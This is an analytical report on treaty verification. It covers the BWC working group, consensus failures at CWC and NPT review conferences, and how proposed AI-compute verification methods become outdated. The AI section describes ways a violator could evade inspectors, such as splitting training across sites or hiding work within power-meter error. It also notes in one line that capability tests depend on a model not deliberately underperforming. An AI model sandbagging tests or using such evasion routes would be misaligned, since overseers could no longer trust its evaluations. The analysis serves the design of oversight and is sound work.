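The group was to recommend "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", preferably before the end of 2025, but it missed that date. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has since kept revising a draft report, and the group has used nearly all of its sixty days.

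#### Two new mechanisms

The 2022 conference also asked for recommendations on two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology for the parties and another to organise help with the peaceful uses of biology.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, which Meyer issued in October 2025, sets out how each mechanism would work. Under the science mechanism, every party could nominate one expert to a large Review Group. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 independent specialists would add findings and recommendations to that group's review. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions. All of these bodies would be purely advisory.

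For cooperation, a steering group of 20 states would recommend projects, the annual meeting would approve them, and donors would pay for them through a voluntary fund. The draft would also raise the support unit's staff from four to seven. In February 2026 delegates agreed on the staffing paragraph but left the number of staff blank.

The science mechanism could help with verification by shortening the time it takes to notice a problem. In February 2026 delegates agreed that temporary groups would need 60 days' notice to meet, or less if their members consented. In August they agreed that the Review Group should report to the parties every year and compile its findings for each review conference. But faster advice will matter little if nobody can act on it for up to five years.

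CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a core dispute among delegations over whether the annual meeting may take substantive decisions to keep the convention up to date, or whether only a review conference may. The dispute extends to small matters. In August, according to the UN's automatic transcript, Russia was ready to accept a paragraph on replacing scientific advisers who leave mid-term, except for a bracketed phrase that gave the annual meeting a role.

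When the 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of work, it handed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. Some delegates would like to follow this precedent if a future conference fails to complete a task the new mechanisms depend on.

In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a briefing note for the Pugwash movement of scientists, Espona, Roul and colleagues (2026) treat an institution, a verification regime and a science review as three parts of one requirement. The working group has come closest to agreement on the science review, but its text on verification mostly postpones the choice of measures.

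#### The text on verification

On compliance and verification, the main recommendation is to set up another working group. By February 2026 delegates clearly agreed that the 2027 review conference should create it. Under the October 2025 draft it would develop concrete measures, possibly legally binding ones, and meet for 20 days a year, though that figure was still in brackets. Its topics would include:

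- mandatory declarations, and how they relate to the yearly returns;
- checks on site and from a distance;
- how different measures could reinforce each other;
- ways of investigating an alleged breach quickly;
- whether the convention needs its own organisation.

The VEREX experts would have recognized much of this list. The draft also suggests looking again at measures from earlier studies and encourages states to test methods with industry, then send the results to the new group. Those trials could be the most useful part. Laboratory methods have changed enormously since 1993, and governments could learn now, without a review conference's permission, what an inspection team with modern genetic sequencing can establish at a vaccine plant.

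Two old disputes took up much of the drafting in 2026. One was whether to keep the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which the parties had accepted in 2022. Some delegations say that no effective verification system can be voluntary. Others accept a binding core but want to allow voluntary additions. The United States raised further questions about the phrase in August.

The other dispute was over what verification should cover. In February the United States proposed limiting the new group to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Other delegations wanted to check compliance with the whole convention, including the duty to cooperate under Article X. CBW Events (2025) had reported the same division in August 2025, but also agreement that there must be some way to investigate alleged use.

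On 21 August 2026, a Dutch diplomat partly resolved the dispute by replacing two contested paragraphs with three that follow the structure of Article I: prohibited activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The plenary accepted them within minutes. The new wording settles some of the topics experts may discuss, but states have yet to discuss which sites to inspect or who would enter them.

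Delegates also completed the section on the yearly returns that day. Under the October 2025 draft, the parties would begin a review of the forms at the 2027 conference and repeat it once every five-year cycle. Keeping to that schedule would be an improvement on the past thirty-five years, but a new kind of laboratory could still go unreported for several years before the parties changed the forms.

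#### What 93.5 per cent means

Meyer's staff colour-code the draft. Green text has formal agreement, yellow text has agreement from informal talks, and the rest is open. Roughly 60 per cent was green or yellow at the start of the February session and 75 per cent at the end. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that, by the support unit's count, the share had reached 93.5 per cent by the close of the August session.

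That figure measures the quantity of text and is a poor guide to how hard the rest will be. The passages still open in August included the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting, trade restrictions, and money from donors that are not parties to the convention. Even green text is provisional, because states may go back on any paragraph if they do not agree on the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm yellow passages that they had accepted in informal talks.

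The technology under discussion has continued to advance during the talks. When Meyer opened that session, he pointed to recent reports of researchers using artificial intelligence to design viruses not seen before in nature, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them. The next day, delegates compared the six official language versions of older texts to establish that "biannually" had meant every two years.

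Meyer also told delegates that if the 2027 conference only starts new processes, it may take until the eleventh conference, in 2032, to put their results into effect. He wanted the group to identify decisions that the 2027 conference could carry out immediately. Verification could take longer, because the proposed new group would normally report in 2032, and the parties would then have to negotiate and ratify a binding agreement. They could shorten the wait by calling a special conference, as they did in 1994, and the October 2025 draft keeps that option open.

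The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's *Session Program* (2026). The session's result was still pending in early December. The annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and sending the parties back to where they were before 2022. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events doubts that many governments would then pay for another four years of talks. He reports that some delegates have already begun to wonder about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an alternative forum. Talks there could cover investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice those investigations need. But the Protocol does not ban developing or producing the weapons, so the talks would not address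 secret laboratories, the problem negotiators failed to solve in 2001.

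## Consensus, linked disputes and the expected wait for a change

The BWC's working group needs every party's agreement to finish its report, and in practice a review conference under any of the three treaties needs it to adopt a final document. The written rules are less strict. Under the CWC, consensus is a custom and not a legal requirement, as Albalawi and Burck (2023) point out in an analysis for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, so a two-thirds vote would be enough. The OPCW's annual sessions have voted on substantive matters, including budgets, but its review conferences have decided such matters only by consensus.

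Before the 2023 conference, according to CBW Events, some governments were interested in adopting the final document by vote, while others saw political drawbacks. The delegates voted only on who should hold office. The Eastern European states had put forward three candidates for two vice-chair posts, and in a secret ballot of all the parties, Lithuania received 91 votes, North Macedonia 86 and Russia 45.

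The NPT conferences' rules of procedure also allow a vote on substance as a last resort. *Behind the Scenes* (Potter, 2023) describes a preparatory meeting that year at which Iran refused to let the chair issue a summary of the discussion. Potter believes Iran would certainly have lost a vote, but the chair did not want to be the one to break with consensus, so he withdrew the summary.

A conference president also has some discretion in judging whether consensus exists. Putting a draft forward for adoption forces any opponent to object in public. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) notes that the presidents did this in 2015 and 2022, but Viet did not in 2026. Viet explained that he had seen there was no consensus, so nobody had blocked it. A party can therefore stop a text without formally opposing it.

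### One document for every dispute

A final document covers the whole operation of a treaty, from inspection schedules to the conduct of particular governments. Delegations often treat it as a package and agree to nothing until everything is settled. A government that wants a concession on one subject has more bargaining power while it withholds consent to the rest. Packages also allow trades, such as more verification in return for more help with peaceful uses.

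The drawback is that delegates have to settle every subject before they can adopt text on any of them. Suppose a document contains eight disputed subjects, and delegates have a 90 per cent chance of settling each. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of settling all eight would be 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. In practice the outcomes are linked, and a good trade can settle several subjects together. But a single dispute that nobody can settle blocks the text on all the others.

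#### The chemical weapons conferences of 2018 and 2023

In November 2018 the CWC's parties were divided over attribution, a task that a majority had voted to give the OPCW five months earlier. Albalawi and Burck see Russia's opposition as part of a policy that began with its military intervention in Syria in 2015 and hardened when Britain accused Russia of the 2018 poisonings.

The parties allowed only five working days for the next conference, compared with eight in 2018 and ten in 2013. They also had ten years to review, because the 2018 conference had produced no agreed account of the first five. Four ambassadors led informal talks on the hardest subjects: governance of the organisation, industry verification, the threat from chemical weapons use, and attendance by non-governmental organisations.

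By Wednesday night the talks on industry verification and on attendance seemed to have workable solutions. On Thursday morning the Mexican ambassador who chaired the Committee of the Whole said he was "reasonably optimistic" about some of the paragraphs on chemical weapons use. That afternoon he told the plenary that agreement was impossible. His *Report by the Chairperson of the Committee of the Whole* (Zabalgoitia Trejo, 2023) credits the four ambassadors with reaching agreed language on almost all the paragraphs on industry verification, staffing, outside participation and counter-terrorism. *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023) reports that Russia and Syria blocked the document because they objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons.

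Several participants, including Russia and the conference chair, blamed the lack of time, but Albalawi and Burck argue that more days of talks would not have changed policies already set in capitals. The 2018 conference supports their argument, since it was three days longer and failed over a closely related dispute. With more time, delegates might have completed the remaining technical paragraphs, but Russia and Syria would still not have accepted the document containing them.

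#### The nuclear conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

In 2015 the dispute was about a proposed conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015) reports that Egypt and other Arab states insisted on holding it by March 2016, a date the American negotiator called unrealistic. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the text. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (2015), this surprised some delegations because they had heard little about the Middle East talks and had spent most of the four weeks arguing about disarmament.

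In 2022 Russia would not accept references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. In 2026 the United States insisted on naming Iran. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that Iran would not accept this and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. However, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that something else might have prevented agreement in 2026 if Iran had not. Viet's last draft had dropped paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections, which displeased Japan,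 South Korea and some European states. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe how a paragraph on nuclear sharing (the stationing of one state's nuclear weapons with its allies) shrank to a non-committal acknowledgement and then disappeared. A president can make consensus more likely by deleting contested paragraphs, but any resulting agreement then covers less.

The disputes of 2018, 2023 and 2026 were largely about the evaluation of findings, particularly who may accuse a state of a violation and whether all the parties will endorse the accusation. None of the five conferences broke down over inspection procedures. Text about those procedures failed because it was in the same document as the disputed passages.

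### How long a problem waits

The expected wait for a final document can be estimated roughly from the review interval and the share of conferences that reach agreement. Let T be the interval in years and p that share. A problem that appears at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next conference. If that conference fails, the problem waits another T years, and it may do so several times. When each conference has the same chance p of succeeding, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p. So:

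mean wait = T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

The CWC's parties adopted final documents at three of their five conferences, in 2003, 2008 and 2013. The NPT's parties did so at four of their eleven, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. The 1995 NPT conference is hard to classify because the parties extended the treaty but failed to agree on a review.

| Record, with T = 5 years | p | Wait for the next conference | Added by failures | Mean wait |
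|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| NPT, 5 of 11 (1995 counted as a success) | 0.45 | 2.5 years | 6.0 years | 8.5 years |
| NPT, 4 of 11 | 0.36 | 2.5 years | 8.8 years | 11.3 years |

In all three rows, failed conferences add more to the wait than the time until the next scheduled conference does. The formula can also be written as T(1/p − 1/2), so halving the interval would halve the wait if p stayed the same. For the NPT, raising p to the CWC's level would have nearly the same effect as halving the interval.

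These figures are only illustrative. The CWC's five conferences are a very small sample, and if one had ended differently, the estimate would be 3.8 or 10 years instead of 5.8. The NPT's three recent failures may not be a trend, because even with an unchanged p of 4/11, any three conferences in a row would all fail about a quarter of the time.

The formula also treats the conferences as independent, but their outcomes are linked. The CWC's parties brought the same dispute to two consecutive conferences, and the first one's failure left more work for the second. One contributor to *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the NPT's failures since 2015 mainly to growing discord among the nuclear-weapon states, which persisted between meetings. When failures cluster, some waits are much longer than the average. Even if the 2028 CWC conference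 and the 2031 NPT conference both succeed, a problem that appeared just after the 2013 CWC conference will have waited 15 years, and one that appeared just after the 2010 NPT conference will have waited 21. These are the worst starting dates in recent decades, but governments cannot choose when a problem appears.

Even the first term is probably too low. The chair of the CWC's working group circulated a draft text in April 2023, so a problem discovered in May, when the conference met, would have had little chance of being added to the text.

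The larger difficulty is that a final document may not change any verification method. The 2008 CWC conference reached agreement, but the revised method for selecting chemical plants came more than three years later. If the suspended 2001 conference is the BWC's only failure, its parties reached agreement at eight of nine conferences, which gives a mean wait of only 3.1 years for an agreement. Yet the BWC has no inspectors. Delegations can agree more often when they leave out the issues that divide them, and under the BWC that has usually meant leaving out verification.

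### How far consensus is to blame

Potter calls Iran's success in 2023 an extraordinarily dangerous precedent because one state overrode the majority and erased the record of the meeting. According to the United Nations, the American representative complained at the close of the 2026 conference that Iran had held the other parties hostage. Neither would have happened if two thirds of the parties could adopt a text.

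But a vote would have achieved little in 2026. An NPT final document has no legal force of its own, so its authority depends on every party having accepted it. If the majority had outvoted Iran, Iran could have said that it never agreed to the text. A majority text would also carry less weight in interpreting the treaty, because the Vienna Convention's rule refers to agreement between the parties.

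Voting can do more under the CWC, where a majority can give the Secretariat a task. By May 2023 the investigation team that states created by vote in 2018 had published three reports on five cases in Syria. However, the losing side has never accepted the decision. States that oppose the team also oppose funding it, which has led to several votes on the OPCW's budget at annual sessions. Rozei reports that in 2023 the head of the Russian delegation told the review conference the decision was "destroying the integrity of the CWC" and intruded on the powers of the Security Council. The vote produced investigations but also a lasting dispute, which probably helped to prevent agreement at both of the following review conferences. For a state that wanted the attacks in Syria investigated, the result was arguably worth the dispute. But a contested vote would be a poor way to adopt a new inspection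 procedure that depends on the losing side opening its factories.

Defenders of the present practice also argue that failed conferences do less harm than it appears. Guthrie, in CBW Events, described the working group's year of preparation as in many ways the true review of the convention in 2023, and suggested that states could turn the wording they had agreed into specific decisions at a later annual session. The OPCW's Director-General said that the common ground found at the conference would guide the organisation's work. But the main proposals of 2023 apparently remain unadopted, so agreed wording may remain usable after a failed conference but still need someone to put it to a vote or seek a new consensus.

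The OPCW's existence and budget do not depend on a review conference, so its inspectors carried on as usual when the 2018 and 2023 conferences ended without agreement. Albalawi and Burck expected the Chemical Weapons Convention to withstand another five years without one. The BWC's support unit is more exposed, since a review conference has to renew its mandate.

The OPCW lost guidance on questions where governments disagree. For example, states were divided over the priorities of the laboratory and training centre it opened in May 2023. Some wanted the centre to concentrate on international cooperation, while others saw it mainly as a place for forensic work. A final document might have settled the matter. Albalawi and Burck also warn that repeated failure may make states doubt whether they still share the convention's norms.

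Consensus lets any party block a decision, but technical text is lost to political disputes only because both are in the same package. Adopting the uncontroversial parts as separate decisions would therefore address the problem more directly than voting on the whole package. The NPT's parties did this in August 2022, when their review conference could not agree on a substantive outcome but still agreed to set up a working group on reforming the review process.

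### Attempts to reform the NPT review process

The working group met in Vienna from 24 to 28 July 2023, with 101 states taking part. According to the United Nations' *Report of the working group on further strengthening the review process* (2023), the group had to recommend ways to improve the "effectiveness, efficiency, transparency, accountability, coordination and continuity" of the process. Delegates skipped the usual general debate, and Potter reports that for the first four days they actually responded to one another.

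The European Leadership Network's *An overview of State Parties' proposals submitted to the Working Group* (2024) lists many proposals from states, such as abolishing the subsidiary bodies that work alongside the main committees and reviewing the treaty article by article. The proposal with the most support was for nuclear-weapon states to report in a standard format on the number, type and status of their warheads and delivery systems, and for other parties to discuss the reports at future meetings. Britain, France and the United States were open to setting aside time for these discussions. Russia wanted each nuclear-weapon state to decide how much to disclose, and China argued that reporting was not the same as disarming.

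On the last day, the Philippines tried to save something from the talks by proposing to reserve time for national reports and keep discussing the other ideas. Four states worked the proposal into a joint text. Late that evening, China accepted the text on condition that a reference to the chair's draft was removed, but Russia insisted on substantial changes. Many heads of delegation had already left, so the chair, the Finnish diplomat Jarmo Viinanen, ended the negotiation and issued 26 recommendations on his own authority.

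The European Leadership Network argues that an overwhelming majority supported these proposals and that the supporters should carry them out themselves. This is sound advice for reporting, because a nuclear-weapon state can publish a report and take questions on it without anyone's permission. It would not help with states that refuse to report, or with changes to the conference timetable, which all parties must agree on.

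The parties tried again at their last preparatory meeting, in spring 2025, but could not agree on a decision about reforming the review process to make agreement easier. Arms Control Today's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* reports that this impasse also ended work on a separate package of recommendations for the 2026 conference.

In 2026 a subsidiary body held three meetings on the subject, and Viet's drafts included a section on it. Early drafts required the nuclear-weapon states to present their reports in interactive plenary sessions in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy, the final draft required presentations only in the next cycle, dropped the interactive discussion, and moved the presentations to a "private plenary".

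After Viet announced that there was no agreement, the United States proposed adopting the seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan supported it. Russia rejected the idea, and China objected to picking out one part of a package. Chatham House names Iran as a third opponent. The proposal failed for lack of consensus, although the parties had adopted a similar separate decision four years earlier.

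The Netherlands and other states proposed a shorter interval, with the next conference in 2030 after two preparatory meetings instead of three. If the parties made a four-year interval permanent and kept agreeing at the same rate, the mean wait in the formula would fall from 11.3 to 9 years. But the sponsors presented the plan only a day before the conference closed. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), Viet reports no consensus on the plan, and the parties then settle on 2031 within minutes.

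Four years of effort produced a week of good discussion and recommendations that the parties never adopted. The most useful change in practice may have been that Viet circulated his first draft early, which he could do as president without asking the parties to agree on a reform.

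## Which parts of AI verification go out of date, and how fast

How long an AI agreement could go without revising its verification methods depends on how quickly those methods would become outdated. The evidence on this so far consists of engineering proposals and measurements of how chips and models have changed.

Two reports from July 2025 cover most of the proposals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two tasks for inspectors: confirming that the work large data centres declare follows the rules, and confirming that nobody is doing large-scale work without declaring it. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They avoided defining it by today's leading chips because consumers may someday own equally powerful ones.

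*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the pessimistic assumptions that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that better algorithms might drastically increase what a given amount of computation can do. It still concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computation within a few years if they made a serious effort, though not today.

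### The proposed methods and what they depend on

A chip registry would record every AI chip when it leaves the factory and each time it is sold or moved. Inspectors would visit a random sample of registered chips to check that they are where their owners say. The method works only if a small number of known factories make all the chips that matter, and if unregistered chips are too few or too weak for a violation. The second condition is already somewhat doubtful, since Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

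Chips sold before the registry began are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the chips to a particular site. Epoch AI searched public sources for large facilities, so an inspectorate with legal powers should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

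Inspectors can use satellites to find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. This method depends on large training runs needing large buildings. At a known site, inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants.

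Inspectors would also want to know what the chips are doing, and one option is to build that check into the chip. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of each job. The record is only as reliable as the chip's security. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip.

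Another option is to measure from outside the chips. Devices on the cables between servers could log a random sample of the traffic, and power meters could show whether the chips use more electricity than their declared work needs. States could fit some of these devices to chips already in use. However, the cable devices are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key, and someone could hide a small job within the power meters' margin of error.

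Software can infer the type of work from similar signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But this was in a cooperative setting, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Accuracy also falls when a developer splits training among several cloud providers.

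One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make training physically harder to disguise. Its Article VII includes limits on how quickly chips can exchange data, which are meant to let the machines run inference (the computation a finished model does when it answers users) but not large-scale training. The limits can do this only if training needs much more communication between chips than inference does.

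Inspectors could also check the records of a declared training run. The developer would make its code, data and saved intermediate results available under technical protection, and inspectors would re-run randomly chosen segments on chips they trust. Results that roughly match the record are evidence that it is genuine, but a cheat might be able to fake a record that passes, so inspectors would need further tests. Harack and colleagues suggest doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured. The method depends on inspectors having suitable chips and being able to reproduce the training.

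Capability tests check what a finished model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They depend on questions that distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and on the model not underperforming on purpose.

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, but they work best when a violation involves many people. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people a developer needs.

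### How fast these conditions change

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best hardware figures. It uses data collected on about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, and fits trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. The full dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, because many owners publish little.

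| What changes in the leading systems | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total performance | 2.5× | 98× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 10× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 10× |
| Power needed | 2.0× | 32× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 25× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 4× |

In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at an American national laboratory, with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance and needed about 300 MW of power. The V100 provided more than 90 per cent of the performance in the dataset between 2019 and 2021, but the A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up over half by July 2024. Chips that an inspectorate bought to re-run training would be a generation behind within two or three years.

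#### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to get the same result from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by first combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one capability score for each model. They then related that score to the computation used in training:

C = k × ln(F) + b

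Here C is the capability score and F the training computation in FLOP, while k measures how much extra computation helps. The last term, b, measures the quality of the algorithms, so it rises when developers find a better way to train. To estimate k, the researchers looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same method at different sizes, and obtained an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

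e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold figure is very uncertain because k rests on only three families. Two of them give a fourfold or fivefold yearly fall and the third gives a twentyfold one, and the overall range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. When the researchers looked only at the models with the best algorithms at any given time, their central estimate was a ninefold fall per year, with a range of 3 to 40. They assumed that the rate is the same for small and large training runs because they had too little data to test this.

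The pace of progress can also change. In the same data, leading models' capability scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such changes early. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38 per cent of simulations where the pace had not changed. An inspectorate could therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a change.

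#### Changes without a yearly rate

Some of the most important changes are harder to measure, including the move of computation from pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This was central to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Ho and colleagues' data, which end in late 2025, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. So the dominant way of improving models changed within about a year, although none of these studies measures how much computation moved.

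Producing all those attempts is inference, which makes verification difficult. A developer can run many copies of a model in parallel with little communication between them, then use the results for training. A limit on communication designed around pre-training could fail to restrict much of this work. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss all of it, along with any extra computation used to run the finished model.

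Training over several sites also has no measured yearly rate, but there is a clear reason to expect more of it. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if the trends in the table continued, the leading system of June 2030 would need two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, equivalent to nine nuclear reactors. They think developers could probably get the chips and the money, but that power would be the main constraint. Splitting a training run among several sites is one way to deal with that constraint.

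Capability tests go out of date faster than anything else on the list. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A test that is far too hard is equally uninformative, since every model scores near zero. Inspectors would need tests between these extremes, which means harder tests for each new generation of models.

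### A worked example: the 10^26 FLOP threshold

Suppose that an agreement applies to training runs above 10^26 FLOP because, when states sign it, a model needs that much computation to gain some dangerous capability. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs only

10^26 / r^t

If the fall is threefold each year, the threshold is too high by a factor of 1.7 after six months, 3 after one year and 243 after five years. Threefold is the low end of the range that Ho and colleagues give for the models with the best algorithms. Their central estimate for leading models is sixfold, which would make the threshold too high by a factor of 2.4 after six months, 6 after one year and 7,776 after five years.

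A 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 96,000 chips of the type used in the earlier 10^25 FLOP example.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Error after 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | Chips needed for a 30-day run after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96,000 |
| 3× | 1.7 | 3 | 243 | 400 |
| 6× | 2.4 | 6 | 7,776 | 12 |
| 50× | 7.1 | 50 | about 312 million | Less than one |

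The last row is unrealistic, because no one should expect a fiftyfold yearly improvement to last five years. It implies that a single chip could finish the job in about 13 minutes. The sixfold row is somewhat doubtful too, because it applies a rate based on a few model families to much smaller training runs. But faster chips would lower the numbers in the table further. If performance per chip kept growing 1.6-fold a year, about 40 of the chips on sale five years later could do the work of the 400 in the threefold row.

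The uncertainty matters as much as the central figure. The threshold might still be right after one year, or it might be 50 times too high. If the same range applies each year, the error after five years could be anywhere from zero to a factor of hundreds of millions. Even if negotiators agreed on which capability worried them, they could not calculate today what the threshold should be in the fifth year.

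A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models. The largest training runs have grown four to five times a year since 2010, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. Inspectors would have more and more runs to check, while a developer with a better algorithm could reach the original capability without crossing the threshold. Raising the threshold would solve the workload problem, but it would let developers train even more capable models without inspection.

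A search by satellite would begin to fail once the run needs less than 10 MW at a single site, the level at which satellites are reliable. At about one kilowatt per chip, the 30-day run needs 96 MW. If better algorithms cut that threefold each year, it would drop below 10 MW after about two years, or after about 15 months if they cut it sixfold. Even with today's algorithms, a violator could stay below 10 MW at each site by spreading the run over ten months, which takes about 9,600 chips, or by dividing the 30-day run equally among ten sites.

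### What changes slowly

Factories for advanced chips are still few and hard to copy. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably remain true for some years. Ansari is more worried, because he thinks the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls feasible is getting shorter.

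Power supply and large buildings also give inspectors something stable to look for. A developer cannot quickly conceal a site like Colossus, which in early 2025 needed as much electricity as 250,000 households. The largest systems are becoming easier to see as their power demand doubles each year. But older levels of capability are becoming harder to find, because developers can reproduce them on less equipment.

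Installed chips are replaced slowly because they are so expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100 chips at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. Slow replacement helps a registry, since a chip recorded this year will probably still be worth tracking in a few years, but it hinders any method that needs new features inside the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters for counting FLOP would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all.

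If engineers built today's limit permanently into such a meter, the limit would be badly outdated by the time the meter came into use, because even at the threefold rate, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of more than 400 after five and a half years. Ansari describes a design in which small circuits on the chip count down a usage allowance and check licences, so whoever issues the licences could change the allowance without replacing the chip. Devices outside the chip avoid much of the delay, and Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install some of them after only several months of focused work.

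### Which methods would fail and which would last

| Method | What makes it outdated | How soon | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Violations that need only a few chips | Gradually, as checking costs rise | Tracking of new chips from the factory |
| Search for hidden data centres | Smaller runs and training over several sites | Two years or less in the example | Detection of the largest sites |
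| Records signed by the chip | A security flaw | Without warning | Records from chips without the flaw |
| Power meters | Violations smaller than the margin of error | Possibly within months | Detection of large discrepancies |
| Limits on communication between chips | Reinforcement learning and training over several sites | No measured rate | Switching the chips off |
| Re-running training records | New chip models and training methods | Two or three years for the chips | The procedure, with new equipment |
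| Capability tests | Models that reach the top score | Months to years | The secure facility in which inspectors run them |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. As the computation needed for a violation falls, inspectors have to find smaller facilities that look more like ordinary buildings, and they have more buildings to rule out. Monitoring at known sites is more durable because it covers each chip individually, so a chip in a monitored building stays under observation whether a violation would take 100,000 chips or 100.

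Durable methods can still come to require more work, as random checks of a chip registry do when a violation needs fewer chips. Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who check about 300 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If a violation needs only 100 chips, they have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. If it needs 12, as in the sixfold row of the threshold table, they have to check about 22,000, more than a fifth of the total. The method still works, but at some point putting cameras on every rack would be simpler.

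With power meters, the margin of error sets a firmer limit. Suppose the meters at a site with 100,000 chips leave 5 per cent of its activity unexplained. The owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP over a year. This is too little for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP. But if the computation needed falls threefold each year, it drops below 6 × 10^25 FLOP after six months, and the hidden computation is enough. Baker and colleagues therefore think methods that measure from outside the chip are best suited to the early stages of an agreement, unless society becomes better at withstanding misuse and it takes more computation to cause harm.

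Some methods can be partly updated. A neutral data centre with agreed security rules could run a new capability test as easily as an old one, so inspectors could change the tests without rebuilding the facility. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep part of their tests secret, since developers can otherwise train models to pass them. Inspectors' right to choose a random segment of a training record and re-run it also does not depend on the chip model. But they would need newer chips to do it, and for reinforcement learning they would also have to reproduce large amounts of model output, which can vary slightly between runs.

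Switching chips off is the crudest measure and the slowest to go out of date, because inspectors can confirm that a chip is off without knowing anything about the latest training methods. The draft treaty requires owners to do this if its technical body judges that current verification methods cannot give enough assurance about how the chips are being used. A shutdown also stops legitimate work, so governments would have a strong incentive to keep the more precise methods up to date.

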